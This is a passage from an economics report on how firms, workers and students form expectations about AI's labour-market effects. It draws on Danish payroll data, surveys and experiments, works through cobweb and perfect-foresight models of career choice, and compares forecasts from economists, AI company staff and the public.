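The question may also miss the kind of change in the hiring example. A firm with 50 employees that would have hired three more without AI still has 50, so its manager could easily answer "no change". Economists can use payroll records to detect hiring that didn't happen, if they can estimate how many people a firm would otherwise have hired.

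Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used Danish records of every wage payment to study firms that first used AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment departed from that trend, compared with similar firms that didn't use AI. Adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

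The employment gap came from reduced hiring, and layoffs did not rise. The number of employees with less than two years at adopting firms fell by about 24% relative to trend. Employment was 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in others. Wages didn't change. All of the decline was at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend.

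Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. Their method extends two years of growth for another three, so if adopters grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, they would fall further below trend every year even without AI. The gap did widen steadily, which is consistent with this. But the decline was much larger in exposed occupations, which supports AI as the explanation, since an ordinary slowdown in growth would not obviously affect those jobs more.

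These results fit poorly with the US survey, in which large firms expected cuts and smaller ones did not. The two studies cover different countries and use different size cutoffs, but a forecaster who assumed that AI would cut jobs mainly at large firms might be wrong. The national effect in Denmark was too small to detect because the AI adopters that shrank employ few people.

The Danish records also can't show whether firms hired less because AI was already doing the work or because they expected it to do so later. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, so some may have been acting on expectations.

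### What would show that executives are biased

Executives' three-year forecasts run to late 2028, so it is too early to judge them. The first forecast economists can check is for 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026. That is only about 0.3% of US employment, too small a change to detect in national statistics, so researchers will have to ask the same firms what happened. They will learn only what managers think AI did, because nobody can observe how many people each firm would have employed without it.

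Executives' past accuracy gives some reason to take the forecasts seriously. In the *Internet Appendix* to their paper, Baslandze and colleagues compared executives' one-year forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs with what the same firms later reported. The averages for 14 industries from 2022 to 2025 were close to the outcomes. But the comparison did not cover employment, and averages can be accurate even when many individual firms are wrong. Executives also missed the strong recovery in revenue in 2021, which suggests that they do worse when conditions change suddenly.

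Executives' reports for 2025 show a possible sign of bias. On average, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8%, but their own figures for its effects on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue comes later, partly because employees still spend time experimenting and learning. The revenue and employment changes that executives expected for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%, the same gain they reported for 2025. If the changes they later report for 2026 again imply a gain well below 1.8%, the gap will look more like overoptimism and less like delay.

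The same test applies to jobs. When a technology is improving, executives can reasonably report no effect so far and still expect job cuts within three years. But if they keep giving the same two answers for several years, that would suggest bias.

### Do beliefs change hiring?

Firms that expect a lot from AI may hire less for other reasons, so economists need to change managers' beliefs and see whether their decisions change too. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with German tax advisers, most of whom run small firms.

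Between November 2024 and April 2025, the economists emailed advisers from Germany's official register and received 1,736 usable responses. They first asked what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated. They then randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group saw only its own answers. The others also saw estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, either for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled occupations, or all four. Everyone then gave new estimates.

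Almost all respondents' initial beliefs were below the institute's estimates. The table shows how much the average belief rose in the group that saw all four estimates.

| Occupation | Institute's estimate of automatable tasks | Rise in belief, points |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 13.1 |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 12.2 |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 9.1 |
| Auditor | 57% | 9.3 |

Changing beliefs this much changed several plans:

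- The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points, from 71%.
- The share planning further training for staff rose by about 5 points, from 76%.
- Expected profit growth rose by 2.6 points and expected revenue growth by 1.6 points, but expected wage growth rose by only 0.3.

Plans for hiring and dismissals over the next three years did not change by a statistically significant amount. The economists also matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements for April to August 2025. Advisers who had changed their beliefs were 0.15 points more likely to have advertised a job, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.50.

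However, only 1.3% of firms advertised a job in that time, so a fall of 0.19 percentage points would mean about 15% fewer firms advertising. The experiment rules out a collapse in hiring but not a moderate reduction. The plans it recorded for three years ahead are more informative, and on average they show little sign of a reduction. Among advisers who already used AI regularly, the information somewhat reduced plans for both hiring and dismissals, as a firm would if it expected to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

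The hiring example suggests why the others didn't react. Beliefs affect hiring only if they lead a firm to expect a job to end before the firm recovers its costs. An adviser can learn that software could already do more of a clerk's tasks without concluding that the job will disappear in two years. Tax clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023, and German law reserves some tax work for licensed advisers. Government rules fix many of the prices, so advisers profit from AI mainly by serving more clients with the same staff. A call center that can serve only a fixed number of callers might react very differently.

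### Layoffs before AI can do the work

Dismissing people because of what AI may do later is harder to justify than not hiring. In the hiring example, a firm that dismisses someone two years too early gives up 16,000. It may still dismiss early if it needs cash, if dismissals will cost more later, or if it thinks investors will approve.

*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Some companies began laying people off before they spent much on AI, to free up money for it, but Ma does not report how many. A firm that cuts jobs to pay for AI may not expect AI to do those jobs.

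Share prices hardly moved on average after layoffs that companies linked to AI, although they jumped for some, such as the payments company Block. Investors may have doubted that the cuts would raise profits, or may have already expected the cuts. Angelo (2026) reports a similar result from a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions were not linked to higher returns. This could be because companies cut jobs too early, or because the cuts had little to do with AI.

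Early layoffs could also delay the gains that firms expect. Ma and colleagues found that employees' Glassdoor reviews became much more negative about AI after their companies announced AI layoffs, and that productivity was lower at firms whose employees disliked AI. Failing firms also have unhappy employees, so the link may not be causal. If it is, laying people off too soon in expectation of gains from AI makes that expectation less accurate, because employees who fear for their jobs are less willing to use AI.

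### What surveyed expectations add to a forecast

A forecaster who lets a model solve for firms' beliefs has to assume how far ahead firms see. Using survey answers instead can change when a forecast shows job losses and how sudden they are. Suppose AI will take over 100 jobs at the end of year five. A fifth of the staff leave at the start of each year, and hiring costs and returns are the same as in the first example. A firm that sees AI coming replaces departing staff in the first three years but not in years four and five, because those hires would last two years or less.

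| Firms that foresee AI | Staff in year 3 | Staff in year 4 | Staff in year 5 | Layoffs when AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 31%, as in the German survey | 100 | 94 | 89 | 89 |
| All (perfect foresight) | 100 | 80 | 64 | 64 |

With perfect foresight, more than a third of the jobs disappear before AI arrives, entirely through reduced hiring. With the 31% share from the German survey, only about a tenth do, and the layoffs at the end are much larger. A government that planned unemployment benefits from the perfect-foresight forecast would prepare for the wrong year. The 31% is only a stand-in, since the surveyed managers expected less hiring in general, not that AI would take over a particular job.

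If AI arrived late, firms would have 36 vacancies for every 100 jobs in the case where they had all expected it on time, and 11 in the middle case. Young people who could not find work in years four and five would have missed out on work experience because of a wrong forecast.

Surveys also show that a model that assumes perfect foresight can greatly exaggerate what firms expect from AI. If firms in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario had perfect foresight, they would already be planning for AI to raise US GDP by 32.4% by 2030. US executives' answers around the start of 2026 imply a gain of only about 1% over three years, and the longer period accounts for little of the difference. A forecaster who thinks the extreme scenario is likely should therefore expect firms to be surprised, and hiring to adjust late and abruptly.

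The executives gave these answers by January 2026, for the years to 2028, so like other measured expectations they can go out of date and don't reach far ahead. Highfill and Samuels recommend allowing for how uncertain and inconsistent firms' expectations have been. One way is to run the forecast twice, once with the average answer and once with individual firms' answers, because one firm that expects to cut 10% of its jobs and nine that expect no change will hire differently from ten firms that each expect to cut 1%.

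## What workers expect, and how that changes job search and training

When firms expect AI to take over a job, they can stop hiring for it. Workers in that job can also act early, by looking for another one or retraining, and students can avoid the field. Their choices depend on how they think AI will affect their own work, which may be very different from what employers or forecasters expect.

### How likely workers think it is that AI will take their job

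Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked respondents to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with workers who used AI at work averaging 25% and those who didn't averaging 18%. Before March 2026 the researchers put this question only to AI users, so the survey can't show whether the average worker's fear has grown.

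Workers disagree widely. Among those who don't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, compared with 40% of those who do. One in ten AI users put it above 50%.

In a 2024 New York Fed survey, US workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. The actual rate was about 16%, so workers were not too pessimistic overall. A yearly chance of 13% adds up to about 24% over two years, and a 20% chance of losing a job to AI alone would account for most of that. Either workers expect AI to cause many extra job losses, or their answers are too high. Some people may find a cause more likely when a question names it, and unsure people tend to answer closer to 50%, which would raise the average.

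Workers who use AI more are also more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Among workers of similar age and education in similar occupations, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point increase in the chance they saw of losing their jobs. The more fearful half of AI users were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics, and the less fearful half for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can replace by watching it do their core tasks, but the link could also exist because people whose work AI does well have more reason to use it.

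In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of about 1,300 household heads, the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. Over the same period, the share rose from zero to 14% among respondents with doctorates and from zero to more than 11% among those with professional degrees.

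These percentages are shares of people, so they don't conflict with the 20% average probability. A worker who sees a one-in-five chance of losing their job may or may not call that a worry. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Another survey, *What is Work For?* (2026), found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

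Worry in the Boston Fed survey was highest among people who were unsure whether AI had made them more productive. About 21% of them feared for their jobs, compared with 6% of those who strongly agreed and 6% of those who strongly disagreed that it had. Heavy users may therefore worry mainly when they don't feel AI makes them more valuable.

In 2025, many more workers expected AI to cut jobs in their industry than worried about their own job. 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65% expected this, but only 3% worried about their own job. Both beliefs can be right if the cuts are small, since most workers keep their jobs when an industry cuts one in twenty. If the cuts are large, many of these workers will lose jobs they weren't worried about.

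### Are the fears wrong?

Hartley and colleagues compared workers' fears with what had happened to jobs. They took other researchers' ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up, and used them to predict what share of its workers would use AI. They checked whether job postings fell more, or layoffs rose more, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in occupations with higher predicted use.

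For every extra 10 points of predicted AI use, job postings were 2.7% lower, and the share of employees who became unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, was 0.14 points higher. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the results rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise in the monthly share of more than about 0.37 points.

The economists conclude that the fears "are not borne out". That fairly describes the past, but the comparison doesn't test the beliefs. The data on postings end in February 2025 and the data on layoffs in November 2025, while the workers who gave the 20% average in March 2026 were talking about the period up to March 2028. Even the AI users who answered in early 2025 were describing a period that runs into 2027. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing job losses that haven't arrived or misreading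 their own experience with AI.

Even if the test covered the right years, it would struggle to show that workers' fears are wrong. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, and those in the less exposed half at 16%. That gap of 5 percentage points over two years is about 0.2 points a month. If predicted AI use differs by about 10 points between the two halves, the layoffs data would be consistent with the workers being exactly right.

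Workers' overall level of fear is easier to check. If AI put 20% of workers out of a job over two years, about 0.9% would lose their jobs each month, nearly doubling the normal flow into unemployment. No such increase had occurred by late 2025, so the workers can be right only if job losses rise sharply.

One version of the test did find a significant effect. When the economists used a measure of exposure from Anthropic, based largely on how people use its AI, postings fell by 11% for each extra 10 points of predicted use. They put little weight on this result because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, in which case weak demand would explain both the AI use and the drop in postings. The objection is reasonable, but a measure based on actual use may also better identify the work that AI is taking over.

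Workers can also have reason to worry even if they are wrong to expect a layoff. In Denmark, firms that adopted AI shrank by hiring less, without more layoffs. If that pattern spreads, people will keep their current jobs but find it harder to get new ones, which the survey's question doesn't cover.

### Telling people that AI is coming

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people adjust their plans when they read forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in professions from software engineering to nursing. The text gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group saw no forecast.

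UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and did not increase support for retraining programs, limits on automation or a universal basic income. The three texts combined made people somewhat more worried about unemployment from technology. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text raised worry significantly on its own, perhaps because readers found that date more credible.

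This is what Bayesian learners would do if they thought the early dates were hype. It also means forecasters can't assume that publishing a forecast changes what people believe. But AI tools were far weaker in March 2024, so people may now take an early date more seriously.

In an experiment by Aoki and colleagues, workers in the US and Japan revised their beliefs after they were told how many jobs AI could replace, even though they were given no date. Beforehand, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, participants in both countries expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within one year and 20% within five. Over ten years, they expected 30% in Japan and 33% in the US. The one-year forecast was for spring 2025, and it was far too high. Around the end of that year, nearly all the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues still saw no effect on employment.

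Participants changed their longer-term beliefs more than their one-year beliefs, as people do when they are less sure. In the US, those who came to expect more job replacement also expected their own jobs to require fewer skills, and they were no more willing to learn to use AI. Fear can therefore discourage training, because workers who think AI will make skills less valuable have less reason to learn them.

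### When it pays to look for another job

Suppose a worker earns 50,000 a year and would lose half a year's pay, or 25,000, if AI took the job. A safer job pays 2,000 a year less, or 4,000 less over two years. Moving pays off if the chance of losing the current job within two years is above 16% (4,000/25,000).

A worker who held the survey's average belief, a 20% risk to their job, would move to a safer one. But about half of workers put the risk below 5% and would stay, so a forecaster who gave everyone the average belief would predict far too many moves. The safer jobs would also pay less if many people applied for them at once.

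Forecasts of layoffs depend on how many workers leave early, because a firm that wants to shrink needs fewer dismissals if more of its staff have already left. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, workers quit more often if it was easy to find a job last month, so their fears about AI cannot make them leave.

Fear may affect pay even if nobody changes jobs. In the Boston Fed survey, workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive were about 14% likely to say they were now readier to ask for a raise, compared with 3% for those who neither agreed nor disagreed, the most worried group. Those who strongly agreed make up only 6% of workers, so their effect on overall wages is probably small.

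### Choosing an occupation

Economists usually model the choice of an occupation as a comparison of lifetime earnings. A student works out the value of each occupation j as

value of j = −(cost of training) + E[ w(0) + β·w(1) + β²·w(2) + … ]

where w(t) is the occupation's pay t years into the career and β is the weight on each year relative to the one before. The student picks the occupation with the highest value. Most models give students perfect foresight or rational expectations about future pay.

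Suppose one career pays 80,000 a year until AI arrives and 50,000 a year afterward, while a second pays 65,000 throughout. Both last 40 years and cost the same to train for, and the annual discount factor β is 0.95. The first career is the better choice only if AI arrives more than 11 years after it starts. A student who begins a four-year degree in 2026 would start work in 2030, so AI would have to arrive after about 2041. That student would choose the second career if they believed the 2030 date in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and the first if they believed the 2060 date.

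If workers could switch careers without losing anything, everyone would start in the first career and leave when AI arrived. The harder it is to switch later, the more people's beliefs at 18 matter.

AI can also make a career less attractive without threatening its senior jobs. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study how automating junior work shifts earnings to later in life. The delay lowers the present value of careers that depend on experience, so fewer people enter them and experienced workers become scarcer.

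For example, suppose pay in the first five years of a 40-year career falls from 50,000 to 20,000. With β at 0.95, pay in the other 35 years has to rise by about 10,500 a year to make up for it. Students will factor in that increase only if they foresee it, because senior pay today doesn't yet include it. The paper supports its main predictions with evidence from industrial robots in the US.

### Students who follow today's wages

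In an older model, Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), students have no foresight and respond to the salaries engineers currently earn. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* illustrates the result with the founding of NASA in 1958, which raised demand for engineers. Training new engineers takes four years, so salaries jump. More students choose engineering, and when they graduate there are too many of them. Salaries fall, enrollment drops and the next shortage begins. Economists call this a cobweb because its path looks like one on a supply and demand graph.

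AI could start such a cycle by reducing demand. Suppose that

wage = 200 − graduates

graduates = 50 + 0.5 × expected wage

The wage and the number of graduates both start at 100. AI then reduces what employers will pay, so that the wage becomes 160 minus the number of graduates. Students with perfect foresight expect the wage that actually results, which means that

wage = 160 − 50 − 0.5 × wage

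The solution is a wage of 73.3, with 86.7 graduates. If students saw AI coming before they enrolled, the market gets there at once.

Students who expect current wages to continue still expect 100 when AI arrives, so 100 of them graduate and the wage falls to 60. The next group expects 60, so only 80 graduate and the wage rises to 80. Students may also overreact. If they think the 200 will fall to 100, they expect a wage of 33.3 and only 66.7 of them train. Employers then compete for too few graduates and pay 93.3, almost three times what the students expected.

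| Students' belief rule | Wage, 1st group | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Unanticipated shock, then perfect foresight | 60 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Adaptive, correcting 30% of each error | 60 | 66 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Current wage | 60 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Exaggerated fear, never revised | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

With the current-wage rule, each error is half the size of the last one and in the opposite direction, because each extra 1 of expected wage attracts 0.5 more students in the second equation. If it attracted 1.5 more, the errors would grow. Muth's farmers face the same problem when they plant before they know the price.

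Fearful students would eventually notice that graduates earn 93.3. If they then began choosing based on current wages, 96.7 people would train and the wage would fall to 63.3, so an exaggerated fear could cause a shortage of graduates and then a glut.

### Which rule fits the evidence

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, replied to the cobweb account with a model in which students look ahead. In the notation of QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, N is the number of working engineers, n is the number of new students and k is the years of schooling they need. With δ as the share of engineers who stay in the profession each year,

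N(t+k) = δ·N(t+k−1) + n(t)

Engineers' wages fall as the number of engineers rises, and the number of students who enter engineering depends on the present value of the wages they expect after they graduate. Fewer students therefore choose engineering when many others are already enrolled, because they expect to compete with those students for jobs.

According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, Ryoo and Rosen tried modeling students' wage expectations as based on estimated future wages, past wages, both, or only current wages. They concluded that enrollment responds strongly to career prospects and that a model with some forward-looking behavior fits US data reasonably well. If they are right, enrollment swings less than the cobweb model predicts.

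Past data may not show which rule workers follow, however. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, a study of the market for teachers, found that the two kinds of model fit almost equally well, even though people could have forecast large changes in demand. But the models gave strikingly different results when simulated. A forecaster who picks a rule because it fits past enrollment could therefore get the response to AI badly wrong. The backward-looking account also has a good record. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a thesis that extended Freeman's model, tracked engineering enrollment accurately from 1948 to 1986.

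Participants at the National Academies workshop where Ryoo and Rosen presented their model pointed out that turning points are the hardest thing to forecast and appear in the data only years later. If AI is a turning point for an occupation, students are likely to predict its job market least accurately when they most need to get it right.

### Computer science students

The clearest response so far is in computer and information science programs, where enrollment has fallen for two years while total US college enrollment has held steady or grown. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), and from two articles that report its earlier data, National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* and Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its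 Luster*.

| Change from a year earlier | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | |
| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The two fall-semester declines at four-year colleges add up to about a fifth. The drop among new students is probably much larger, because most students in any year enrolled in earlier years. In a program with four classes of 25, a 12% decline means 13 new students replaced 25 graduates, if nobody switched majors. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors and 34 juniors majoring in computer science.

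Some students have switched majors. *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes one who started in business analytics but reconsidered because AI could now do the statistics and coding she was learning. The enrollment decline has other possible explanations besides fear of AI. Hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), and students may be reacting to that whatever its cause. The number of international graduate students in all fields also fell by 4.3% in spring 2026, which would reduce graduate enrollment.

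The timing of the decline in computer science enrollment fits students who learn slowly or follow current conditions better than it fits perfect foresight. At the University of Tennessee, enrollment rose for nine years to 672 in 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT came out, then fell by 17% the next year. Students who had foreseen AI's effect on programming jobs would have started leaving sooner. A recovery in hiring should raise enrollment if students mainly follow current conditions, but make little difference if they are looking ahead.

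Students are not leaving every field in which AI can do some of the work. Data science and data analytics programs were growing quickly and had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, found no general move away from AI-exposed degrees. It suggests that AI's effect on jobs may still be too unclear to guide a choice of major, and that degrees may change to fit the technology.

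Students who started in fall 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030, and nobody knows yet whether too many or too few of them chose computer science. If AI takes over programming faster than students leave the field, there will be a glut like the one that pushed the wage to 60 in the example. If cheaper software greatly increases demand for people who can build it, employers will face a shortage.

Experiments could show how much beliefs about AI affect these choices. In *Adapting to AI*, a registered field experiment, economists plan to give some undergraduates information about how AI has changed various occupations and then track their majors through university records. The trial runs until 2036. Data collection for *Anticipating AI*, which tests how beliefs about AI's progress affect decisions to learn, ended by September 2026.

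### People who have already trained

Even if students had perfect foresight, their career choices couldn't change the size of an occupation quickly. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every stage of a 40-year career, a fortieth retire each year. With no new entrants, it takes eight years to shrink by a fifth. If AI cuts demand by a fifth in three years, older workers have to leave or accept lower pay.

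Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that economies adjust more slowly to an innovation when the work it benefits requires skills that differ more from those used elsewhere. Older workers then find it hard to move into that work, so the adjustment depends on young people entering the workforce. An earlier version, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (2019), compares young people's choice of skills to business investment. Just as firms invest when capital is worth more than it costs to replace, young people choose a skill when its expected future pay is high relative to the cost of learning it. The speed of adjustment therefore depends on what young people expect different skills to pay.

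Older workers considering retraining make the same calculation with fewer working years left. Suppose retraining costs 60,000, including lost pay, and leads to a job that pays 8,000 a year more. With an annual discount factor (β) of 0.95, the extra pay is worth about 103,000 to someone with 20 years left to work, more than retraining costs. If that person expects AI to reach the new occupation and end the extra pay after five years, it is worth only about 36,000. Workers may correctly predict what will happen to their current job and still not retrain, because they doubt the next one will last.

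Workers may also lack money while they move to new work. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models displaced workers who take time to change jobs and can borrow only a limited amount. Firms automate too quickly because they ignore how far automation lowers workers' incomes early on, when those workers can't borrow enough. In the model, a government should slow automation even if it doesn't want to redistribute income, and doing so raises welfare by 4%. Slowing automation still helps substantially when social insurance is generous.

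A displaced worker can know exactly when their income will recover and still be unable to pay the rent until then. A forecaster who assumes perfect foresight can therefore still find a reason to help displaced workers, as long as the model limits how much workers can borrow.

### What each belief rule implies for retraining aid

Without borrowing limits, the case for aid depends heavily on the belief rule. In the wage example, perfect foresight produces 86.7 graduates, and the table shows how many more or fewer each rule produces, rounded to whole numbers. A positive number is the number of graduates who would have to move to another occupation for the rest to earn 73.3.

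| Students' belief rule | 1st group | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanticipated shock, then perfect foresight | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, correcting 30% of each error | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Current wage | 13 | −7 | 3 | −2 |
| Exaggerated fear, never revised | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

A forecast that assumes perfect foresight has no surplus graduates, so retraining aid looks useless because of that assumption. If the shock is unanticipated, one group of graduates needs help, and the retraining program can then close. If students have adaptive expectations, meaning they predict future wages from past ones, they keep entering a shrinking field and the program has to last longer, although publishing good wage forecasts might be cheaper.

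If students follow current wages, late aid to leave an occupation can do harm. A government that sees the wage fall to 60 and takes one training period to respond would move people out just as the occupation is 7 graduates short. If students overestimate the danger, such aid would worsen a shortage, and the government would do better to encourage enrollment.

Ryoo and Rosen, writing about engineers, argued that subsidizing technical training ahead of demand is a mistake unless policymakers know more about future demand than students and employers do. To justify such subsidies for AI, governments would have to show that their forecasts are better than those of students and employers, and the available forecasts disagree. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared several projections of which occupations AI can take over and found considerable differences.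 They averaged five projections to give career seekers a clearer signal, and found that healthcare jobs offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure to AI.

Enrollment in health programs has grown for several years, and at four-year colleges it rose another 6.2% in fall 2026. If retraining programs also send displaced workers into health care, pay there may fall. A worker deciding whether to retrain as a nurse needs a forecast of how AI will affect nursing and how many other people will train as nurses.

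## Disagreement about AI among economists, AI staff, firms and the public

In most models with rational expectations, a nurse, a hospital manager and an investor all have the same forecast of what AI will do to nursing. Moll objects that ordinary people couldn't work out the forecasts these models assume they have, but even economists who know the models disagree about AI.

### What five groups forecast

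For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average, because they had to forecast many outcomes and explain their reasoning.

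Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, it assists people, for example by writing literature reviews of the quality a capable PhD student would produce. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the US, overall and assuming rapid progress. Labor force participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, now about 62%.

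| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' growth forecasts for the next few years are almost identical, and somewhat above the 2% that most official and private forecasters expect. The first column alone might seem to support assuming a single shared forecast.

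But the medians don't show how much individuals disagree. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. A quarter of economists put the chance of slow progress at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

Economists also expect far more change in jobs than in growth if AI progress is rapid. In that scenario, they expect labor force participation to fall 7 points, from 62% to 55%. They expect a fall of 2.8 points in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points, or about 10 million people, to AI.

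According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists who expected modest growth noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and said that shortages of power and chips could also slow AI. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

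### What economists disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They also asked each forecaster how uncertain they were and used the answers to split the variance of the forecasts into four parts.

Suppose two forecasters both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would leave growth at 2%. Forecaster B gives it a 30% chance and thinks it would raise growth to 4%. In any scenario, each thinks growth could easily be 1 percentage point higher or lower (a standard deviation of 1).

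Their combined probability of rapid progress is 20%. B thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as A does, so B's forecast for that scenario gets three quarters of the weight. Their combined forecast for the scenario is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5%, which is 1.5 points above their combined forecast without rapid progress.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Share in the example | Economists' actual share, growth to 2030 |
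|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1² = 1 | 66.2% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.2 × (0.25 × 1.5² + 0.75 × 0.5²) = 0.15 | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 1.5² × average of (0.1 × 0.9) and (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.34 | 22.4% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 1.5² × 0.1² = 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

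The second and fourth rows show the disagreements. Economists disagree about AI capabilities, but by their own estimates this matters little for growth. A and B differ widely on how likely rapid progress is, but this adds very little variance because even B expects rapid progress to add only 2 points to growth. Economists expect it to add about 1 point, so an economist who gives it a 20% chance expects only about 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%.

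The result may partly reflect the method. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, although economists disagree most about how likely the slow scenario is, so their calculation counts that disagreement as one about economic effects. For example, one economist might give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while another gives them 17%, 65% and 18%. With the median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress, the two differ by about 0.28 percentage points on growth without rapid progress. A difference of that size accounts for a little under 1% of the total variance, which is several times the 0.3% in the table but still far below 16.1%.

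A bigger gap in the evidence is that few people with extreme views took part in the survey. Someone who expected AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario could only choose that scenario, so their high growth forecast would look like a disagreement about economics. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward them.

The first row matters most for modelers. For growth, each economist's own uncertainty matters far more than their disagreements with one another, so a single forecast with realistic uncertainty describes them better than perfect foresight does. Disagreement matters much more for long-run jobs than it does for growth, accounting for about 40% of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2050. Almost all of that disagreement is again about economic effects.

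### The public and the staff of an AI company

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the 10,980 US adults in Korinek and colleagues' survey with 1,334 Anthropic employees. Both groups answered in August 2026.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
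| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

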